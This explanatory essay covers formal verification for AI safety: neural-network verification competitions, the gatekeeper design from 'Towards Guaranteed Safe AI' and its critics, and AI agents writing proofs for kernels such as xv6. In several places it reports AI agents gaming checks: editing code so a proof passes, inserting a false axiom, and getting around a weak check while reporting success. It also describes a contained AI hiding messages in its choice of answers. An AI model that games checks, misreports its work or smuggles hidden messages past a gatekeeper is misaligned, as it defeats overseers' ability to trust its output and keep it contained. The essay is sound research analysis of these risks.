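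## What would have to be proved about an AI system?

The answer depends on what the guarantee should cover. Proving that an AI agent can't escape its sandbox is much like verifying seL4 and mostly needs labour. Proving that a tiny change to a picture never changes a neural network's answer needs computing power, and the amount can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Proving that a learned controller won't cause a blackout also needs a trustworthy model of the power grid. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that a chatbot will never do harm, so nobody can start on a proof.

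| Property | Example | State of the art in 2026 | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the software around a model | An agent can open only the files it has permission for | Proofs about seL4, with 8,700 lines of code | Labour |
| Local property of a neural network | Slightly changing every pixel never changes the label | Competition problems with up to 138 million parameters | Computing |
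| Limit on harm from a learned controller | A controller barely increases the risk of a blackout | Competition problems with two to six state variables | Knowledge of the environment, then computing |
| General conduct of a frontier model | A chatbot never gives harmful advice | No agreed specification | Knowledge |

### The software around the model

A frontier model is a huge collection of numbers that does nothing until ordinary software runs it. An inference server receives requests, feeds them to the model and returns the answers. If the model works as an agent, a sandbox lets it run commands but limits the files and network connections it can reach. Engineers can prove properties of these programs without understanding the model.

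For a sandbox, the central invariant could be that every file the agent has open is on its list of permissions. The engineers would have to prove that each operation preserves this invariant, as with the train doors in the B-method example. The proof is easy for opening a file, because the sandbox checks the list first. It is harder for removing a permission, because if the agent already has the file open, the same operation must also close the file and any copies of the connection that the agent has passed to other programs. The seL4 team had the same kind of trouble with deletion.

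The proof would cover any output from the model, so it would hold however capable the model became, provided that the hardware worked and the model had no other channel to the outside. But an agent allowed to send email could still send a harmful message.

An inference server is harder to verify because it handles many requests at once. If two requests take ten steps each, the server can interleave those steps in 184,756 orders. With three requests, there are about 5.5 trillion. A proof can cover all these orders without checking each one, but its invariants have to hold at every point where a step from another request might run. The server also reuses memory, so the engineers would have to prove that it never assigns one user a block of memory that still contains another user's conversation.

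As its tools improve, ARIA hopes to handle systems such as concurrent software, distributed software and code verified against models of the hardware. A large inference server combines all three, and ARIA warns that a direct proof may not be feasible for complex concurrent software. A sandbox for one machine is a more modest target than such a server.

The seL4 group recorded rates of 0.6 to 1.4 person-years per thousand lines. At those rates, verifying a 10,000-line sandbox by hand would take roughly 6 to 14 person-years, or more if its parts depended heavily on one another. The shortage is mainly of labour, since people know how to state and prove these properties, and AI-written proofs could reduce the work.

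### Small changes to a neural network's input

A neural network is also a program, and its instructions are simple. It multiplies and adds numbers and, in the most common design, replaces negative results with zero. But the proof of the sorting program followed the programmer's reasoning step by step, and a trained network has no such reasoning to follow, because its numbers were chosen in training for giving good results.

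Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower. They take a picture that the network labels correctly, let every colour value rise or fall by a small amount, and try to prove that the label stays the same. This property, called local robustness, is easy to specify because it doesn't require a definition of what a cat or a stop sign looks like. As with the sorting program, testing every input is impractical. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even changing each value by at most one step gives more than 10^1,400 possible pictures.

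Verification tools use bound propagation, which works out how high and how low each neuron's value can go. Suppose a network has one input, x, which says how much brighter or darker a picture is than the original and lies between −2 and 2. It has two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x + 1)

score = 4a − 2b + 2.5

The network recognises a stop sign if the score is above 0, so the task is to prove that the score is above 0 for every x in the range.

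The simplest version of the method passes ranges through the network. Since x lies between −2 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 3. The score is lowest when a is 0 and b is 3, which gives 4 × 0 − 2 × 3 + 2.5 = −3.5. The proof fails, but the network may still be correct, because the method treats a and b as independent when both depend on x. For b to be 3, x has to be 2, and then a is 2 rather than 0.

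A better version keeps x in the calculation by replacing each neuron with a straight line. Within the range, b is never above ¾(x + 2), the line that joins its values at the two ends, and a is never below ⅜x. Substituting these gives:

score ≥ 4 × ⅜x − 2 × ¾(x + 2) + 2.5 = −0.5

The terms in x cancel out. The bound is much closer to the truth but still not good enough.

The last step splits the range at 0, where neuron a starts to respond. If x is 0 or less, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is 0 or more, a equals x and b equals x + 1, so the score is 2x + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5. The proof is complete because these two cases cover every x.

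Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools still work this way, using graphics processors to calculate linear bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound.

### Why exact checking is hard

Each split settles whether one neuron is active or stuck at zero. If 50 neurons are unsettled, there can be 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them, but no known method does so for every network, and there is strong reason to think nobody will find one.

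The competition includes a set of networks built from logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT. Such a puzzle asks whether one can make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "p or q or not r". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then a neuron that calculates

max(0, r − p − q)

is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtract the neurons for all the clauses from 1, and the result is 1 only if every clause is true. Extra neurons detect inputs between 0 and 1, which the specification then excludes. Proving that the output can never reach 1 is now the same task as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

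A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems that computer scientists can translate into 3-SAT. They have failed for decades to find a fast method for these problems, and most of them believe none exists. The argument holds even for networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output, so the difficulty doesn't depend on depth.

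The argument concerns the worst case, and practical networks can be much easier to verify. One of the oldest problems in the competition involves 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them, individual questions took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per question.

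### How far the tools have got

Thirteen tools competed in the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams for the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182.

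One of the organisers also ran the winning tool on 60,000 questions about image classifiers and gave it up to 1,000 seconds for each. It settled 95% of them. These are four of the six networks:

| Pictures and largest change per colour value | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
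| CIFAR-10, 8 steps out of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step out of 255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

(CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. TinyImageNet has 200 categories.)

The 95% includes many questions that the tool settled by showing that the network was not robust. The networks were also specially trained to be easier to verify, which reduces accuracy. The one meant to withstand changes of eight steps misclassifies more than two in five unaltered pictures. Widening the first network improved its accuracy by less than two percentage points but more than doubled the number of undecided questions. Across all six networks, the undecided questions alone used about 35 days of computing.

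The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was added in 2022, and no larger network has been added in the four years since. Some of the questions about it are very narrow, allowing only a single pixel to change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 language model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, almost 3,000 times as many as VGG-16.

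Besides being larger, language models are harder to bound than the network in the example because they are transformers, which multiply the values of neurons together. The competition has two small vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three. Their proposers reduced the number of layers to make the problem manageable and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. Both networks label about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

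The competition includes a problem about language, but it shows how little of a chatbot current tools can cover. One of the problem's two networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns the user's sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the network that takes those numbers, which has about 4,000 parameters. The proposers generated different wordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The tools try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't apply to wordings that land outside the box, and it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

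The tools can be wrong too. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Unlike Isabelle, most don't yet produce a proof that a small, separate program can check, though the organisers want to require this eventually. Rounding is a subtler problem, similar to the overflow in the sorting program. Many tools treat numbers as exact, but the network runs on rounded ones, so an input very close to the borderline can pass on one computer and fail on another.

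The field's main shortage is computing, and labour doesn't seem to be holding it back. Vibecheck's developers had AI write its code, and it came second, settling 3,108 questions with no recorded errors, within 2% of the winner's total. But it relies on methods similar to the winner's, so it faces the same explosion of cases. Buying more computing helps only slowly because, in the worst case, each additional unsettled neuron doubles the work, so a budget twice as large would handle one more neuron. Large transformers will probably need better mathematics as well.

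### Controllers that act again and again

A controller's actions change the situation it faces next, so a guarantee has to cover a sequence of decisions. The usual approach is to find a set of safe states and prove that the system never leaves it.

Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a chemical tank, which must stay below 50 degrees. Once a minute the network can heat or cool the tank by up to 2 degrees. The surroundings can also warm or cool it by up to 1 degree. A verifier has shown that the network always cools by the full 2 degrees when the tank is above 45. Then a tank that starts at 48 or below will stay there:

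- At 45 or below, the worst case is that the network heats by 2 degrees and the surroundings add 1, which gives at most 48.
- Between 45 and 48, the network cools by 2 degrees and the surroundings add at most 1, which gives at most 47.

The set of temperatures up to 48 is an invariant, like those in seL4 and the B-method. For more complicated systems, people can't work out such a set by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to mark which states are safe, then try to verify that the controller keeps the system within them. ARIA favors these "neural certificates" because an AI system can do the hard part, finding one, and checking it is much easier.

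Checking still takes a lot of computation. The 2026 competition has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, such as position and speed, and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The tools have to cover every state in the permitted range, not just those near one example. If each variable had 100 possible values, two variables would give 10,000 states and six would give a trillion. Verifiers can check many states as a group, but a national electricity grid has thousands of variables.

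The guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the environment. Another competition problem concerns the stability of a small drone, and its proposers trained a neural network to imitate the drone's motion. A successful proof would be about the network, and would apply to the real drone only if the two behaved alike.

### The gatekeeper design

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general design for guarantees of this kind. The 17 authors include both of Safeguarded AI's directors. The design has three parts:

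- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, that shows the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In the tank example, the world model is the claim that the surroundings change the temperature by at most 1 degree a minute and the network changes it by at most 2 degrees a minute. The specification is that the tank stays below 50 degrees. The verifier's proof is the two-line argument above, together with the proof that the network cools the tank whenever it is above 45 degrees.

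The gatekeeper sits between the AI system and the world, and lets an action through only if the verifier has approved it. The design's main attraction is that nobody has to understand how the AI system chose the action, or prove anything about the inner workings of a very large network.

The paper ranks world models, specifications and verifiers by level. Level 0 for world models means having no model. The levels above it include simulators that nobody can inspect, models that human experts have checked in full, and, at level 4, models derived from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications go from 0 to 7, and level 7 would cover everything people might want in any situation. Verifiers go from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and a proof short enough for people to read at the top. Dalrymple and colleagues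 think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked.

Gatekeepers also need a plan for when the world model is wrong. If the tank warmed by 4 degrees in a minute, a monitor like those in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme could switch to a simple backup controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) describes a version in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the situation. The verifier may then need to check only two steps ahead, which makes the proof much easier.

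### A limit on the probability of harm

A power grid can fail in a storm whatever its controller does, so no controller could guarantee that there will never be a blackout. ARIA therefore gives, as an example of a specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". With a limit of one in ten thousand, the formula would be:

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) < 1/10,000

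In words, the probability of harm if the system acts, minus the probability if it does nothing, is less than one in ten thousand. If a storm has a 2% chance of causing a blackout when the controller does nothing, the controller may raise that chance to just under 2.01%.

To apply this formula, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, what doing nothing means for a grid, and what period the risk limit covers. Doing nothing could mean leaving the last settings in place or handing control to human operators. The period matters because a controller that added a risk of one in ten thousand every hour would have about a 58% chance of causing at least one harmful event in a year. A limit of one in ten thousand per year would be far stricter.

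The world model has to be even more reliable than the limit itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

For a controller that acts once a second, 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes. To keep the risk from errors in the model below one in ten thousand over that time, ε must be no more than about one in ten million. Confirming that rate by observation with 95% confidence would take around 30 million steps without an error, or almost a year, assuming that errors are independent. A year of records might be enough for equipment that seldom changes, but it would provide little evidence about a kind of storm that didn't happen that year.

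Engineers already have good models of machines such as tanks and drones, and the main obstacle is computing. Much of the physics of a power grid is well understood, but its safety also depends on weather, ageing equipment and what operators do in an emergency. The obstacle there is mainly a lack of knowledge, including data that somebody would have to collect.

### A chatbot that never gives harmful advice

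Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice to show how hard a specification can be to write. Whether advice is harmful depends on the person receiving it. A normal dose of a painkiller that helps one person can poison another who has already taken several. A specification about outcomes would therefore need a world model covering the user's health, what the user will do next and whom that will affect.

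One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. That removes the need to model the user, but it requires a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes, which nobody has for today's models. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

A third option is to choose something easier to measure, such as whether an answer contains any instructions on a banned list. An AI system that is good at reaching its goals may then find answers that satisfy the measure but still do harm. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. Proof can make the problem worse because people may trust a certified system more.

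### Can anyone model an open-ended world?

The main objection to the gatekeeper design is that nobody can get a good enough world model or specification for the dangers that matter most. Ammann names Andrew Dickson's and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's critiques as the two most substantial. The critics argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no proof can be more reliable than the link between those symbols and the world. That link is fairly direct for a program, but it may not exist for a virus, a crowd or an election.

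The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Advocates suggested that such a machine could come with a proof that it will never make anything dangerous. Critics say that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the whole human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one extremely simple bacterial cell. A human body has more than 30 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds said in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

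Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being precise, as long as every statement in it is true. The model of the tank, for example, allows any change of up to 1 degree without predicting the actual change. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. That would mean comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling only a tiny patch of the surface. If none of the viral proteins could help it enter, the virus could not infect anybody.

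This is a real simplification, but she accepts that it would also forbid some useful gene therapies and that the wider defence system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. It would also miss DNA that does harm in other ways, such as by making bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, suggests a more practical approach in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board could draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. The board would then be responsible for the biology, and the proof would cover only software and tamper-proof hardware. That is much more achievable, but only because the proof leaves out the biology, which is the hard part.

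Cautious models are less helpful when an AI system could cause harm by influencing people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by allowing a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting what they will do. This works well for a self-driving car. The model can include a pedestrian stepping in any direction at up to a certain speed, and the car can slow down accordingly. But if a chatbot's world model allowed a user to react to a message in any way, every message could lead to harm, and only a chatbot that sent no messages could be proved safe. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build a cautious but useful model of human psychology, which seems too general a request for any existing science to meet.

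Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system might predict people very well using a model that nobody can read, while a gatekeeper needs a model that people can check. They concede most of this point. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

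Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can criticise them. That is a good reason to build even rough world models, but it is not evidence that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to rely on.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, accuses its advocates of switching from closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible to the most advanced AI when they discuss why it is important. He also thinks that monitoring for surprises would be pointless if the guarantee were real. He is probably wrong about monitoring, because the guarantee depends on a condition that the monitor checks. His first complaint is harder to answer, since the most convincing examples are indeed power grids and supply chains.

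Ammann largely accepts the limit. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She recommends it where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate. She argues that many narrow guarantees could still protect infrastructure and let people get useful work out of a dangerous AI system while keeping it contained.

A contained AI system could still hide a message in its answers. If 1,024 different plans all satisfy the specification, the system's choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for a precisely stated mathematical problem, but hardly for writing a letter or advising a patient, where many answers are acceptable.

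More proof engineers and computers would not help verify the general conduct of a frontier model until somebody knew how to state the property they were supposed to prove.

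## How far does AI-written proof lower the cost?

AI has made proofs far cheaper to write. In 2026 two researchers used AI agents to verify an operating-system kernel three-quarters the size of seL4 in 102 days, with probably less than one person-year of their own labour, compared with 20.5 person-years for the seL4 proof. But people still decided what to prove and how to structure the argument, and there is much less evidence that AI makes that work cheaper.

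### A model proposes, a checker decides

AI-assisted proof runs in a loop. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used a simple version:

1. The model receives a specification and writes a program, with a proof that the program meets it.
2. A script searches the answer for known ways of cheating.
3. The proof checker accepts the answer or lists its errors.
4. If there are errors, the model receives them along with its failed answer and tries again.

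The loop stops when an answer passes both checks or the model runs out of attempts.

Suppose the task is to sort three numbers. The model's first attempt might leave out the last of the three steps, and the checker would report that it can't establish a ≤ b at the end. The model then adds the missing step but doesn't state that c is still the largest number, so the checker can't establish b ≤ c. On the third attempt, the model adds that fact to the proof, and the checker accepts it.

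A sound proof checker never accepts a program that violates the specification, so nobody has to trust the model or read its proof, and extra attempts use only more computing time. Tests don't give this guarantee: if a set of tests lets through one in a thousand wrong programs, a model that makes a thousand wrong attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past them.

People do have to trust the specification. If the sorting specification didn't require the output to contain the same three numbers as the input, a program that always returns 0, 0, 0 would be the easiest to prove correct, and a model optimized to get its answers accepted might well produce it.

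Anyone who relies on a proof also has to trust the checker. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of Lean's small kernel, the part that checks proofs, so people can run the same proof through more than one. Other tools, such as Verus, which verifies Rust programs, rely on large automatic solvers. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) points out that a pass from Verus is a solver's result, which nobody can recheck outside Verus.

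### Small programs

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean having AI write a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus have automatic provers that fill in most of the steps, while Lean needs a more explicit proof.

| Language | Specifications | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
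|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% |

The usual headline figures combine the results of all nine models, so somebody using a single model should expect lower percentages. The figures also exclude faulty specifications and about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Most tasks allowed five attempts.

Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it uses machine integers, which can overflow. The Lean score is low partly because a quarter of the tasks used a new feature of the language, and the models solved only 7.6% of those. They solved about a third of the remaining tasks.

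The tasks are small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code, and most ask for a single function. In a random sample of the successful answers, the researchers found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. So roughly a quarter of the successes proved something other than what the original author wanted.

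Newer models have not made much difference by themselves. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, compared with about 22% for GPT-5 on the same three groups of tasks in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 14.7% for $51, or about 80 cents per solved task.

*AxDafny* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's success rate on DafnyBench rose from 54.6% in one attempt to 88.9% with an agent that kept revising its answers. DafnyBench is an older set of 782 programs that already have code and need only the hints that let the prover finish.

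Some of the strongest results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. When researchers first published Verina, a set of 189 Lean problems, the best general-purpose model proved 3.6% of them and the best specialised provers about 11%, according to *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026). Logical Intelligence now claims 100% for its prover, Aleph. That is plausible given progress in formal mathematics. Four systems score 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), and the cheapest of them costs 56 cents a problem.

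High scores may partly reflect memorization. The reference proofs for VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems for Verus, have been online since May 2026, so newer models may have been trained on them. Even the longest of these proofs adds only 1,777 lines, compared with about 200,000 for seL4.

### seL4's own proofs

The seL4 proofs are a harder test because they rely on thousands of kernel-specific facts and proof commands. In this test, researchers remove a theorem's human-written proof and ask an AI system to prove the theorem again.

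In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (52%), compared with a previous best of 27% on a different selection. It proved 13 of 46 theorems connecting the C code to the design.

These figures overstate the model's ability in two ways. The researchers gave it the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, and finding those is a large part of the work. The 341 successful proofs were also very short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. Giving the model more attempts didn't help much. It proved 37% of the theorems with five attempts at each, 46% with 64, and 52% with 256.

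*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) got further by having the model suggest one proof step at a time. The system runs each step in Isabelle, discards any that leads to a statement with a counterexample, and continues from the most promising result. If it gets stuck, it calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic prover.

| | Share of theorems proved | Share of human proof lines covered |
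|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% | 15.0% |
| He and colleagues' system | 77.6% | 36.2% |

The last column is the better guide to cost, because labour on seL4 was roughly proportional to lines of proof. The system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs had more than ten lines, and those proofs account for much of the total line count. Covering 36% of the lines would save about four of the 11 person-years the team spent on the kernel-specific proof.

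The real saving would have been smaller, because somebody had already stated every theorem, and much of the work on seL4 was discovering which invariants to prove.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 71% of their effort. They gave it the beginning of each human proof and measured how much it needed before it could finish. But this average gives a one-line proof as much weight as a fifty-line one, and it assumes that the expert writes the right beginning at the first try. (The number is odd in another way. If 77.6% of theorems need no human help at all, the average saving should be at least 77.6%, so the simulation presumably used different settings.)

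Both groups used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. Larger models weren't automatically better. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed at a seL4 proof that takes a person three steps. But models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably underestimate what AI could now do on seL4.

### A whole kernel in 102 days

The closest precedent for seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). The proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle and Lean.

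| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof and supporting definitions | About 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by ordinary tools |
| Calendar time | 4¼ years | 102 days |
| Labour on proof and tools | 20.5 person-years | Probably under 1 person-year |
| AI subscriptions | None | Under $3,000 |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
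| Compiler in the trusted computing base | Yes | No |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not count their hours. If both had worked eight hours a day for all 102 days, including weekends, they would have spent about 1,630 hours, a little under one person-year. That is at least a twentyfold reduction from 20.5 person-years. A fairer ratio may be closer to eleven, because they could start from an existing logic for concurrent programs and an official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor. The 102 days do include the time they spent building their own framework on top of these.

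In some respects xv6 was harder to verify. Its designers did not write it with proof in mind, it runs on several cores at once, and it includes a file system that has to survive power cuts. The proof covers the finished machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it.

The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages, whatever the other cores are doing and whenever the power fails. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them. It does not require the system to print anything, so a kernel that froze immediately would also satisfy it, but the researchers ran xv6 to make sure that it responds. They did not prove that one program's secrets can't leak to another, which took the seL4 team a further 3.4 person-years.

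The $3,000 probably understates the computing cost, because it is a subscription price and excludes the cloud machines that checked the proofs. The agents read 174 billion tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process), nearly all of them repeats from a cache. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that would cost about $17,000. This is still less than the cost of employing a researcher for two months, including overheads, and far below the £200,000 that ARIA allows each team for every eight weeks of computing.

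### What the two researchers did all day

They typed at least 6,058 prompts, or about 60 a day. Half of them had 13 words or fewer, and many simply told an agent to finish a particular proof. The longer ones were mostly design decisions.

The agents were good at proving clearly stated facts but bad at inventing concepts that would make facts easy to state. When they reached the file system, they described everything in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the specifications became so long that they could no longer finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then made the agents define files, directories and other abstract objects first, which allowed them to finish.

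Several times an agent worked for days, adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The researchers threw the work away, wrote a more precise request and started again. Three parts of the project needed three rounds of this. The researchers concluded that they had not understood those problems well enough when they set the task.

Every attempt to prove one theorem failed because the theorem was false. The kernel had a bug that could make it lose track of a file's storage. An agent that missed the bug changed the kernel's code to make the proof work, but this failed because the agent had no permission to change the official code. On another attempt, it added the missing fact as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and an automatic report on axioms exposed this.

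A worse error got past the checker. The researchers believed they had a theorem about recovering files after a power cut, until an agent reported that the work was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about saved files. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but nobody had read that far.

### Other systems that AI has verified

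lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that AI agents rewrote in Lean. According to AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions with Claude Code. The main theorem is:

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than 1 GiB

A program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy the theorem, but lean-zip passed zlib's tests, which such a program would fail. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

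Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, had ten AI agents create a small programming language over a weekend and says he did not write a line of it (*Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, 2026). The agents proved 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines, including the correctness of five compiler optimisations. This is far from a full compiler. In February 2026, de Moura described a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written in two weeks for under $20,000, and said AI could not yet prove it correct (*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, 2026).

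The broadest claim comes from Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026). He says that in five weeks, working alone with consumer AI subscriptions, he went from an application through a verified compiler to the design of a RISC-V processor, and that no human reviewed any of the proofs. If others confirm this, the saving will be even larger than for xv6, but for now this is one researcher's account of his own work.

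For ordinary software, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs, produced with almost no human labour, and real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because a trivial theorem adds as much to the count as an important one.

None of these projects has published its human hours.

### Which costs have fallen?

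| Activity | What AI has been shown to do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Find gaps in a draft by trying to prove it | Weak |
| Design of code, abstractions and invariants | Fill in details once people have chosen the main ideas | Moderate |
| Proof search | Cover 36% of seL4's proof lines with a small model; write nearly all of xv6's proof | Strong |
| Review | Remove the need to read proofs, but not specifications | Strong |
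| Maintenance | Repair proofs after small changes, usually within an hour | Moderate |

The maintenance result comes from xv6, whose source code changed 26 times during the project. Proof repairs took a median of 35 minutes and two prompts, whereas even a small local change to seL4 took two or three days to re-verify. But most of the xv6 repairs dealt only with machine code moving to new addresses, which doesn't affect seL4's proof because that proof is about C code. The slowest repair, after a programmer added a check to the code, took 12 hours. Nobody has yet reported how AI would handle a change like seL4's reply permissions, which disrupted invariants throughout the kernel and took a person-year.

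Reviewing takes less work because people don't have to read the proof. To understand the main xv6 theorem, a reader needs about 4,600 lines of definitions out of 1.6 million, plus 21,000 lines describing the processor. But those 4,600 lines are about as long as seL4's abstract specification, so AI has not made that part any shorter.

How much a project saves overall depends on how much of its labour went into proof. If proof accounts for a share s of the cost, and AI makes it k times cheaper, then:

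new cost = old cost × (1 − s + s/k)

On seL4, the kernel-specific proof took 11 of the 22.7 person-years. If AI cut that work to a tenth, the total would fall to about 13 person-years. If it also cut the work on tools to a tenth, the total would be just under five, and more than half of that would be the original design, coding and specification.

AI-written proof would save less on B-method projects. On the Roissy shuttle, proof took 27% of the labour, because an automatic prover already did most of the proving. Even if the proofs had taken no labour, the other 73% would have remained. AI might reduce some of that too, but none of these projects measured it.

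### The specification bottleneck

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering (*Prediction*, 2025). He wrote that seL4 needed half a person-day of proof for every line of code, which is more than bugs cost in most systems. He expected AI to change that calculation, and said it wouldn't matter if a model made up nonsense, because the checker would reject it. De Moura wrote in *Lean* (2026) that lean-zip "was not expected to be possible yet".

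The prediction about cost has held up well. Ten months later, AI wrote almost all the proof for xv6, a real kernel. Kleppmann also said that an expert still had to guide the process, as was the case with xv6, but he could imagine full automation within a few years. Whether ordinary companies will adopt verification is a separate question, and de Moura, as Lean's architect, has a professional interest in the answer.

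Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move to the specification, but thinks writing one is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. That was true of seL4, where the specification and the executable design took half a person-year and the proof took 11. The half person-year somewhat understates the work on the specification, because the team made about 300 changes to it during the design proof and counted that work as proof. On xv6, changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the process.

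Proof also can't catch errors in properties that nobody thought to specify. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The tools proved 49,280 obligations, nearly twice as many as on Line 14. Yet an encoder that worked for only one of its possible settings passed every proof, as did a function for deriving encryption keys that had two things the wrong way round. Only tests with known answers, trials against other software and people reading the specifications could catch such errors, and these checks are weaker than proof. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

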